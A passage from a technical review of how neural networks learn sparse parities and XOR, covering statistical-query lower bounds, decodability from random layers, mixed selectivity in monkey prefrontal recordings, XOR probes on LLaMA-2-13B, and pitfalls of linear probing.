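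A simulation on 100 random bits supports the broader conjecture. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. Its four terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. A network with 300 hidden units learned the terms in this order, with a plateau before each drop in error. The plateau lengths were roughly consistent with the predicted d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. These rates assume that every example is new. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes over the same data could reduce the number of examples to about d^max(L/2, 1).

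### How much training saves when inputs are uniform

A pure parity has no smaller terms to guide the search, and with uniform inputs no single bit gives any information about the label. A separate lower bound then applies to gradient methods. Suppose a learner can use only statistical queries, which here return averages of functions of x and y with values between −1 and 1, each with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches is such a learner, since each entry of the gradient is an average of this kind.

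Because the label y is +1 or −1, any such function has the form a(x) + y b(x). If the label is the parity χ_S, the answer depends on S only through the correlation of b with χ_S. By Bessel's inequality, at most 1/τ² parities have correlation larger than τ with b. For the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer, and it does not depend on S. Each query can therefore rule out at most 1/τ² candidates.

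With 2,118,760 parities of five bits and a tolerance of τ = 0.1, a learner needs more than 21,000 queries. For a fixed tolerance, this number grows in proportion to dᵏ. More accurate averages weaken the bound, which disappears when 1/τ² reaches the number of candidate parities. Averages that accurate take about as many examples as there are candidates. Transforming the label, which makes some Hermite polynomials easier to learn, cannot help here because any function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

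Kou and colleagues nearly reached this limit with sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Their hidden units compute (w·x)ᵏ. A readout can extract the parity from units with every pattern of signs on the relevant bits. For k = 2, for instance,

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

The average gradient of such a unit is zero on the irrelevant weights, because a polynomial of degree k − 1 contains no product of k + 1 different bits. On the relevant weights, it has magnitude k! if each entry of w is ±1. The gradients on individual examples are typically of order d^((k−1)/2), so distinguishing relevant from irrelevant weights takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples. The update ignores gradients below a threshold and weight decay shrinks the irrelevant weights, so about log d steps are enough. However, the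 method has the advantage of knowing k in advance, since the choice of nonlinearity depends on it.

The table compares the cost of learning a k-bit parity with uniform inputs, without constants that do not depend on d or logarithmic factors.

| Method | Hidden units | Order of sample size | At d = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Unlimited | Number of k-bit parities | 3.9 million |
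| Gradient descent, guarantee of Barak and colleagues | About 2ᵏ | d^(k+1) | 10 billion |
| Sign gradient descent, guarantee of Kou and colleagues | Exponential in k | d^(k−1) | 1 million |
| Gaussian elimination | None | d | 100 |

Feature learning thus greatly reduces the width needed, but in these guarantees it reduces the number of examples much less. Sign gradient descent needs fewer examples than the kernel method by a factor of about d/k!, which is only 4 here, and the missing logarithmic factors could reverse the comparison. The method in the last row finds the parity by solving a system of linear equations, so its examples contain enough information to identify the parity. Kou and colleagues also describe a training method that needs only order d examples, but its width and running time are exponential in d.

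### Why one fixed parity can be hard

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two limitations of the query argument. First, the argument lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas the sampling errors in real training are random. Second, it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, so it doesn't explain why networks struggle in practice to learn one fixed parity, the product of all d bits.

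Shoshani and Shamir proved that a specific training procedure fails to learn any parity of sufficiently many bits. The procedure trains a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian initial weights on the loss −yf(x), adding Gaussian noise at every step. For a random Gaussian weight vector w, the squared correlation between a k-bit parity and the indicator of w·x > 0 averages less than 6exp(−k/4). The gradients consist of similar correlations, so they are tiny almost everywhere, and training resembles a random walk. Unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in k, the final loss stays exponentially close to zero, although a network with k + 1 units could reach a loss of −1.

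This theorem concerns very large parities. With 2,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, 1,000 steps and a noise level of 1, it applies only to products of at least 1,658 bits, so it is consistent with the successes on four-bit parities. The initial weights also matter. If they all equal 1, the correlation with the product of all d bits is of order 1/√d, far larger than for typical Gaussian weights.

Parities can be hard to learn even when no local minima trap training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tree tensor networks, which combine the inputs in pairs up a binary tree. For the product of all d bits, these networks have no minimum-norm local minima that would trap training short of a solution. Yet from some starting points, every downhill path has order at least d/2, which means roughly that the loss falls no faster than the (d/2)-th power of the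 distance moved, so the path to a solution is almost perfectly flat at first.

### Noisy parities and the algorithms of 2026

The bounds on fixed features, statistical queries and noisy gradient descent are unconditional, but each covers only a restricted kind of learner. Shoshani and Shamir note that a sufficiently contrived network outside these bounds can carry out Gaussian elimination while it trains by gradient descent on individual examples.

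Random errors in the labels disrupt elimination. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, then with 50 inputs, a set of 60 examples is free of errors about once in 556 tries, so a computer can keep trying new sets. With 1,000 inputs, even a set of 1,000 examples has only about a 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of being free of errors.

Computer scientists widely assume that no efficient algorithm solves this problem, called learning parity with noise (LPN). In the sparse version, checking every candidate takes on the order of dᵏ steps, and they assume that any algorithm needs time d raised to some power proportional to k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm does better when k is small compared with d. If the assumption is true, it limits every method of training any network on noisy parities, including the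 contrived ones. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* gives faster methods for the sparse problem when errors are rare.

Several algorithms from 2026 address related problems without breaking this assumption:

- *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential method for certifying that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance. Its running time only matches that of older algorithms for finding a hidden parity.
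- Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, improves an algorithm for equations that each involve k random bits, while the hidden solution involves many. For k = 3 and an error rate of d^(−0.8), the number of equations needed falls from about d^1.4 to d^1.2. In a sparse parity, by contrast, the hidden solution is sparse and the equations are not.
- Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a quantum algorithm, found by AI at Anthropic, for two structured lattice problems used in cryptography. These problems involve small numerical errors and extra algebraic structure that ordinary noisy parities lack.

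Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, still describe the hardness of learning noisy parities as a foundational assumption of cryptography. A fast algorithm for learning them would remove the limit on training that depends on this assumption, but the lower bounds for fixed features would still hold because their proofs do not use it.

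## When untrained networks make parities easy to decode

The lower bounds for fixed features are weakest for XOR, the product of two bits. Two ReLU units and a constant can compute it. Four units are enough without the constant, because x₁x₂ = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and each absolute value is a sum of two units. If few other inputs vary, even a tiny random layer can make XOR fully decodable.

Suppose the two bits are the only inputs, and each unit computes max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0) with independent Gaussian weights and no bias. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposites, so each unit is positive at exactly one of them, and likewise at exactly one of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit therefore has one of four equally likely patterns of positive outputs. With three or more units and an intercept, a readout can fit XOR exactly unless every unit has the same pattern. The chance that all N units share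 a pattern is 4^(1−N), so three random units are enough 94% of the time and five are enough 99.6% of the time.

### How other inputs weaken the XOR signal

On average over the random weights, XOR accounts for 9.1% of the mean square of a unit with two inputs, and each single bit accounts for 25%. With 98 more random bits in the input, XOR's share falls to about 0.003%, the eigenvalue given earlier for a product of two bits out of 100. A ReLU is linear except at zero, so it combines x₁ and x₂ nonlinearly only on inputs where these two bits affect the sign of the weighted sum. The other 98 bits usually determine the sign alone.

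The signal returns if the two bits are larger than the rest. Suppose x₁ and x₂ together carry a fraction v of the input variance, split equally, and many small inputs carry the remainder. Averaging the ReLU kernel over the inputs gives XOR a share of

[√(1 − v²) + v arcsin v − 1]/2π,

which is close to 0.08v² when v is small. Doubling the two bits' fraction of the variance therefore makes their XOR about four times as strong.

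| Input variance on the two bits | XOR's share of a unit's mean square | Reciprocal of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (100 equal bits) | 0.003% | 31,000 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 310 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 49 |
| 90% | 7.1% | 14 |
| 100% | 9.1% | 11 |

A layer with ten times the number of units listed in the last column is wide enough to explain most of XOR's variance, and the best readout often needs fewer. In the 50% row, where each of XOR's two bits is seven times as large as each of the other 98, about 500 random units are enough, even though all 100 bits vary.

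Repeated inputs also strengthen the signal. If 100 inputs consist of ten bits, each copied ten times, the random weights on each bit's copies sum to a single Gaussian weight, so the layer behaves as if it had ten inputs, with 45 pairs to cover instead of 4,950.

Inputs that are mostly zero also cause little interference. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) considered m yes-or-no inputs of which at most a fixed number equal 1 at any time. They proved that linear readouts of a random ReLU layer can compute the AND of every pair to within ε, with a width that grows as 1/ε² and only as a power of log m. The readout for a pair gives a neuron positive weight if the neuron's weights on the two inputs have the same sign, and negative weight otherwise. For variables that are 0 or 1, a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so XOR becomes decodable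 too.

This theorem is compatible with the dimension argument, which ties the number of features to the number of labels, because the two results measure error differently. If exactly three of 100 inputs are active, a given pair is active together 0.06% of the time, so a readout that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0006. A readout that is off by 0.1 on every example has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is larger than the label's variance, but it can still classify every example correctly.

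### Mixed selectivity and arbitrary splits

Neuroscience experiments often manipulate only a few variables, which makes XORs easy to decode from brain recordings. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have nonlinear mixed selectivity: their response to one variable depends on the value of another. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. They argued that diverse nonlinear mixed selectivity gives the population's activity a high dimension, which lets a linear readout produce many different responses. This dimension collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors.

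Mixed selectivity does not require training. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found it in 99.9% of the 1,000 model neurons in a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are left untrained. Real neurons may mix variables less thoroughly, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

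In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested how many labels a linear decoder could recover. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, and every image then required the opposite action. The eight trial types combined two sets of rules, called contexts, with two actions and two reward values. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

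Eight trial types can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Context, action and value are three of these splits, and their XORs are four more. Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder for each split. Around the time an image appeared, when the neurons still carried information about the previous trial, the average accuracy over all 35 splits was between 70% and 75% in each of the three brain areas. Over the next 900 milliseconds, it was 88% or 89%. Nearly every split was decodable, including those irrelevant to the task.

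Decoding all 35 splits shows that the responses have a high dimension, but it would be strange to conclude that the brain has a dedicated variable for each split. The average responses to the eight trial types are points in a space with one dimension per neuron. If these points span seven dimensions, a flat boundary can divide them in any way, so without noise, seven neurons with random responses to each trial type would be enough to decode every split.

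Which variables count as basic also depends partly on how the task is described. Every image required the opposite action after a context switch, so the XOR of context and action indicates which of two pairs the image belonged to, and that is a visible property of the stimulus.

### Testing a decoder on unseen conditions

Bernardi and colleagues used a stricter test, which they call cross-condition generalization. They trained a decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates the test with red and blue circles and triangles. A decoder learns to distinguish the shapes using only red examples and must then classify blue ones.

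The result depends on how the average responses to the four stimuli are arranged:

- If they form a square, with shape along one side and color along the other, the decoder for shape works equally well on blue examples. XOR is not linearly decodable, because its two classes occupy opposite corners.
- If they lie at random positions in a space of many dimensions, shape, color and XOR are all decodable, but a decoder trained on red shapes is no better than chance on blue ones.
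- If they form a slightly distorted square, XOR is decodable while shape and color still generalize.

A short calculation shows how much distortion is too much. Suppose that changing the shape moves the response a distance B in one direction, and changing the value of XOR moves it a distance C in a perpendicular direction. Among red stimuli, shape and XOR always change together, so the decoder relies on both directions. Among blue stimuli, the XOR direction is reversed relative to shape. The decoder's output for blue shapes is then proportional to

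B² − C².

The decoder classifies blue shapes correctly if B is larger than C, but classifies XOR correctly on blue stimuli only if C is larger than B. In a wide random layer with two inputs, B² is about 2.75 times C², the ratio of 25% to 9.1%. XOR can be decoded perfectly from such a layer, but the decoder does not generalize to unseen conditions.

Far fewer splits passed this test in the recordings. Around the time the image appeared, context and value generalized in all three areas. Action could be decoded in the hippocampus but generalized only in the two prefrontal areas. Shortly afterward, a decoder for context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was right about 90% of the time on the conditions used to train it, but no better than chance on unseen ones.

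Bernardi and colleagues also found that generalization for context dropped by 7 to 11 percentage points on trials where the monkeys made errors. Ordinary decoding dropped by an estimated 5 to 7 points, but this estimate was much less certain and the drop was not significant, so we can't conclude from these data that only generalization tracks performance.

A trained artificial network is a clearer comparison because its designers know which variables it learned. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. All 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four could be decoded from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the decoders for the two trained splits generalized better than chance to digits left out of the decoders' training.

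Learning can create this kind of generalization in the brain too. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares how individual neurons distinguished two contexts in two separate sets of stimuli. The correlation between the sets was −0.15 early in learning (not significantly different from zero) and 0.37 at the end. By then, a decoder trained on one set also worked on the other.

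Accuracy well below 50% is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a decoder to tell whether a player was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder scored 73% on the position of the prey the player was chasing, but 32% on the position of the other prey, because the neurons encoded the other prey's position in the opposite direction. Similarly, when stimuli are represented at the corners of a square, a decoder trained to compute XOR on the red stimuli gets every blue one wrong.

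### XORs of unrelated features in a language model

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reported that a trained language model also makes apparently useless XORs decodable. Marks had set out to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that XORs might be decodable even where a model had no obvious use for them.

The experiment used LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 5,120 activations per layer at each position in the text. Marks took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated statements, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Marks then fitted logistic regression probes to the layer 14 activations at the final period, training each probe on 80% of the statements and testing it on the other 20%.

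Probes could decode the speaker, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. They could also decode the XORs of these labels with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the XOR of the speaker and the presence of "not", which has no obvious use. Marks found the same for texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

As an untrained baseline, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. Probes could still decode the speaker and the presence of "not", but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. A probe that computes OR reaches 75%, because OR and XOR agree on three of the four combinations. A linear readout of two bits can therefore reach 75% accuracy on their XOR while explaining none of its variance, so only higher scores are evidence of a separate XOR signal.

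Marks concluded that random nonlinearities did not explain the result. The shuffled baseline is limited evidence for this, because shuffling also changes how strongly the network encodes the two basic variables. On a larger dataset of 10,000 texts, probes on the shuffled model did badly even at telling whether the second-to-last word was "true" or "false". If a layer barely encodes a variable, it will encode XORs of that variable even more weakly. The larger dataset was made to address a flaw in the first one, where some probes had scored below 50% because the small training and test sets were not independent.

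The replies to the post offer several explanations:

- One commenter passed random bits through ten random ReLU blocks with skip connections. XOR was decodable only when the input contained many copies of each bit. This agrees with the calculation for repeated inputs, and trained language models may encode features redundantly in a similar way.
- Another suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. Any systematic difference of this kind gives a probe some XOR signal.
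- Shah proposed that some XORs are useful and others are accidental. Combining a feature with "not", for example, could help a model interpret negation. Accidental XORs should become rarer as they involve more features.
- A further reply suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

Other attempts to decode XORs had mixed results. One commenter prefixed 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" and probed a different model. Probes for the name and the review's sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. Another group found that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one stage of training.

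### XOR as a by-product of other computations

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a more detailed account based on small trained networks. The networks had 100 yes-or-no inputs, usually with three active at a time, and learned to compute the AND of every pair using 1,000 hidden ReLU units. For any pair of inputs, the units fell into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the four groups give the following outputs.

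| Inputs | A: both weights positive | B: only the first positive | C: only the second positive | D: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks learned to compute AND, which equals 4(A − B − C + D). XOR can be computed from the same units, as (20/3)(B + C − 2D), although training did not require it. Newgas suggests that XORs in language models also arise as by-products of circuits for other logical operations.

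The other active inputs add noise, and averaging over many units reduces it. The variance of the error is of order s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of hidden units. With ten or more active inputs, especially in narrow layers, the networks tended to learn different solutions. In some, the first layer stayed at its random initial weights and the solution relied entirely on the readout. The explanation therefore works best when few features are active at once.

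### How many XORs one layer can hold

No layer could make every XOR of a large set of features decodable. One reply to Marks applied Forster's theorem to all 2ⁿ XORs of n independent features. With 5,120 activations and an intercept, linear probes cannot classify all of the XORs perfectly when n is above 24. The squared-error bound is stricter. When n is 14, explaining half the variance on average takes 8,192 dimensions, more than this layer has.

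Pairwise XORs require far fewer units. A layer of 5,120 units is wide enough, in principle, to represent every pairwise XOR of 101 independent bits. With 1,000 such bits, it could explain only about 1% of the variance of their pairwise XORs on average. The experiments with LLaMA-2-13B varied a few chosen features in otherwise similar sentences, so they do not show that the model represents all pairwise XORs across the full range of text it can process.

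XOR signals also affect how well probes for ordinary features transfer to new data. Marks considered a probe for feature a trained only on examples where feature b is absent. If a and a XOR b are equally strong (B = C in the calculation for colored shapes), the probe's accuracy should fall to chance when b is present. If the direction for a is twice as long as the XOR direction, B² − C² is still 60% of B² + C², so the probe remains correct with a smaller margin.

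The data fit this picture. The speaker and the presence of "not" lay along the third and first principal components of the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward, where the variance is lower. Truth probes transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from ordinary statements to negated ones. In the second case, the relevant XOR is that of truth and negation, which corresponds to a natural feature, whether the statement names the wrong country for the city. That feature would be useful for a language model to represent strongly.

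### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A network with random internal weights can perform much harder tasks if training adjusts how it encodes its inputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the internal layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the readout and the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a vector. For modular addition, they trained 203,776 of about 25.4 million parameters, or 0.8%.

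The four tasks were addition modulo 199, retrieving the value paired with a marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives median accuracy on held-out data over ten runs.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Readout only, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
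| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Only the last column describes a random-feature model. On modular addition, that model scored 47.9% on the training data and no better than chance on new examples. Training the embeddings as well raised accuracy to 100%, with the internal layers still random.

The lower bounds for random features do not apply to a network with trained embeddings, because training makes the hidden features depend on the labels. Apart from a normalization step, each internal layer first multiplies its input by a fixed random matrix, so changing an embedding in the first layer has much the same effect as changing the weights on that input.

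Suppose a network is trained on a parity of five bits out of 50, and it adds up one embedding vector per bit and passes the sum through a random layer with biases. Training still has to find the five relevant bits, but if it shrinks the embeddings of the other 45 to zero, the random layer receives only 32 distinct inputs. Then 32 linearly independent units can reproduce any labeling of those inputs, whereas it would take a million or more fixed features to explain just half the variance.

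Zhong and Andreas found signs of a similar concentration. In the modular addition network with random internal layers, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 42% in a fully trained network. They argue that the method works when a task needs only a few dimensions, and that all four tasks meet this condition.

Networks with random internal layers performed poorly on tasks that need more dimensions. Zhong and Andreas trained networks of width 128 to memorize random values for 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained network recalled 80.5% of them, and one with random internal layers recalled 4.5%. They also trained networks to imitate small, randomly generated transformers of different widths. Networks of width 512 with random internal layers could imitate transformers of width up to about 12, but the error rose sharply as that width grew to 16 and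 then 32.

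## What decoding a hard label would show about a network

Consider a network with 100 random bits as input, a hidden layer of 4,096 units, and a label equal to the product of the first four bits. With random weights, the layer explains at most 0.1% of the label's variance in expectation. Suppose that after training, a linear probe on the same layer predicts the label almost perfectly. The argument that training is responsible has three premises:

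- A probe of the same kind, fitted to the same number of examples, cannot predict the label from the untrained network on these inputs.
- The probe cannot compute the label by itself from the information about the input that the activations preserve.
- The probe predicts the label from the trained network on held-out inputs.

If all three hold, training made the label available to a linear readout. For uniform random bits, this conclusion can nearly be proved. The dimension argument covers any 4,096 features that do not depend on which four bits define the label, including features learned for an unrelated task. If an experimenter picks the four bits at random and a probe then succeeds, the training data almost certainly distinguished those bits from the others.

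Decoding a hard label does not show that the network computes the label as a distinct variable or that it uses this variable to produce its output, though researchers often want to draw both conclusions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, draws similar distinctions. It calls a feature weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new inputs from the same distribution, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still works after changes to the parts of the input that determine the feature. It treats steerability, which is whether the model uses the signal to make decisions, as a separate property.

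In the common case where a network outputs the label accurately, decoding that label from the last hidden layer shows nothing new, because the network's own readout is already a successful linear probe on that layer. Probing can reveal something new only in earlier layers, or for labels that the network was not trained to output.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A linear readout of the raw bits explains none of a four-bit parity's variance, so a linear probe can decode the parity only if the layer computes useful nonlinear features of the bits. A probe with its own hidden layer can compute the parity itself, because an untrained ReLU layer preserves the individual bits well and four hidden units in the probe are enough to multiply the four relevant bits. With enough examples, such a probe could learn the parity as any other network would, so its success would show little about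 the network under study.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn by themselves. They studied ELMo, a pretrained language model, using probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

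| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached a similar score by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points but greatly improved its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

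Control tasks can also reveal differences that an untrained baseline misses. A linear probe's accuracy was almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on an untrained network given the same word vectors (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the selectivity measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. If a network represents word identity clearly, any function of word identity is easier to learn, including a random one.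 Success on a control task may therefore reflect what the network preserves as well as what the probe can learn.

For a four-bit parity, a natural control label is the product of four other bits. A linear probe should fail on this label both before and after training. If the probe succeeds, the experimenter should suspect that the data is flawed or that the network picked out more bits than expected.

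### Fitting any labels at all

Even a linear probe can fit meaningless labels if it has enough features. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n points a linear classifier in N dimensions can reproduce. His count assumes that the classifier's boundary passes through the origin and that the points are in general position, which here means that any N of them are linearly independent.

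Write L(n, N) for the number of labelings that such a classifier can reproduce, and add one more point. Every achievable labeling of the first n points extends to at least one label for the new point. It extends to both labels exactly when some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so

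L(n + 1, N) = L(n, N) + L(n, N − 1).

The solution is

L(n, N) = 2 Σᵢ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to N − 1.

A linear classifier on N features can reproduce all 2ⁿ labelings of n points in general position when n is at most N, and exactly half of them when n = 2N. When N is large, the fraction drops abruptly around n = 2N. With 1,000 features, the classifier can fit all but about one in a million labelings of 1,800 points, and only about one in 100,000 labelings of 2,200 points.

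An intercept adds one dimension, so a probe on 4,096 units can perfectly fit half of all labelings of 8,194 examples. The third premise therefore requires held-out inputs.

Those inputs must also be new to the probe. Ten input bits give only 1,024 possible inputs. If an experimenter draws 10,000 examples and trains the probe on 8,000 of them, more than 99.9% of the remaining examples will repeat an input from the training set. Every label would then appear decodable from a wide random layer. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are learnable for the same reason, since most words in the test set also occur in the training set.

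### Shortcuts through correlated inputs

When the input bits are independent and fair, any function that ignores even one of the four relevant bits has zero correlation with their product, so a probe cannot succeed by finding a simpler substitute. This is not guaranteed for natural data. If a hard label agrees with some simpler property on 90% of inputs, and training has amplified that property, a probe could reach 90% accuracy on a network that contains nothing else about the label. The untrained baseline would reveal this problem only if the simpler property were already decodable from random features.

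Edited inputs can break the correlation, as in the test for strong decodability. For a parity, the prediction should reverse when one relevant bit changes and stay the same when an irrelevant bit changes.

When researchers know the likely shortcut, they can build control labels around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict the success of patching, which inserts a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier positions in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The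 average advantage in AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A learned subspace without a learned function

The most serious objection applies even if all three premises are true. Training may have amplified the four relevant bits without computing their product. Once those bits dominate the input to a layer of ordinary nonlinear units, the product becomes decodable, along with many other functions of the same bits. The probe then correctly shows that training made the label available, but the network may have no variable devoted to it.

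Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, show that amplification alone can be enough. Their method keeps the same kernel throughout and changes only the scale of each input. In one example with 200 random bits, the target is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

Ordinary kernel regression still has a large error with d² examples, or 40,000, because it misses the cubic term. It does capture the linear terms, so its predictions vary more with the first three bits than with the others. Zhu and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the average squared derivative with respect to each input, rescale the inputs accordingly and fit the kernel again. In theory, as d grows, only slightly more than d examples are then enough to learn the whole target, even though no step builds a feature for the product x₁x₂x₃.

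Training on several tasks can have a similar effect. In *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023) studied tasks whose labels are different yes-or-no functions of the same r hidden features, such as parities of random subsets. They proved that one training step on each task's readout, followed by one shared step on the hidden weights, can leave those weights almost entirely within the r relevant directions. With a random ReLU layer added, a linear readout can then learn any yes-or-no function of the r features, even one unlike the training tasks. The number of units and examples required grows very quickly with r but does not depend on d.

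The guarantee of Collins and colleagues requires d to be exponential in roughly the fifth power of r, so it does not describe networks of practical size. Its logic is still relevant to probing. Training a network on x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as separate tasks would plausibly amplify all four bits, and x₁x₂x₃x₄ could then become decodable even though it was never a training label. Damian and colleagues' result on retraining the readout also extends from one hidden direction to r, using on the order of rᵖ examples for a polynomial of degree p. For four directions and degree 4, rᵖ is 256, regardless of the number of inputs.

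### Comparing the target with the other parities

A probe can help distinguish a learned function from a learned subspace if the experimenter also tests it on other functions of the same bits. The comparison below is a calculation from the algebra of parities, not a published experiment.

Four bits have 16 parities: the constant, four single bits, six pairs, four triples and the product of all four. If a layer responds only to the four relevant bits, 16 linearly independent units are enough to make every function of those bits decodable, including all 65,536 yes-or-no labels. Collins and colleagues added a second random layer because they knew of no theorem guaranteeing that one layer is enough in general. For four bits, a direct calculation shows that one sufficiently wide layer of random ReLU units with biases is enough.

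Training can also produce the product in more specialized ways. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes two kinds of network for sparse parity. One has 2ᵏ hidden units, each detecting one pattern of the k relevant bits. The other has a few units that depend only on the sum of the relevant bits, like the zigzag construction for five bits. For four bits, that construction needs four units. Together with an intercept, these units can produce any function of the sum t = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Such a function depends equally on all four bits, so the best readout of a single bit explains only a quarter of its variance.

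*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) analyzes units that raise a weighted sum to the k-th power. In the solution with the largest margin under a suitable norm, each active unit has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero weight on the rest. For k = 4, each unit's output is proportional to (±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ ± x₄)⁴, which expands into a constant, the six pairwise products and the product of all four bits. Isolating the four-bit product requires units with all eight sign patterns, counting opposite patterns as one. These eight units also make every pairwise product fully decodable.

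The table shows how much of each parity's variance the best linear readout can explain in these networks, without noise.

| Hidden layer | Single bits | Pairs | Triples | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide random ReLU layer with biases, reading only the four bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sixteen pattern detectors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight units that compute fourth powers | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
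| Four units that read the sum | 25% | 17% | 25% | 100% |
| One unit equal to the product | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

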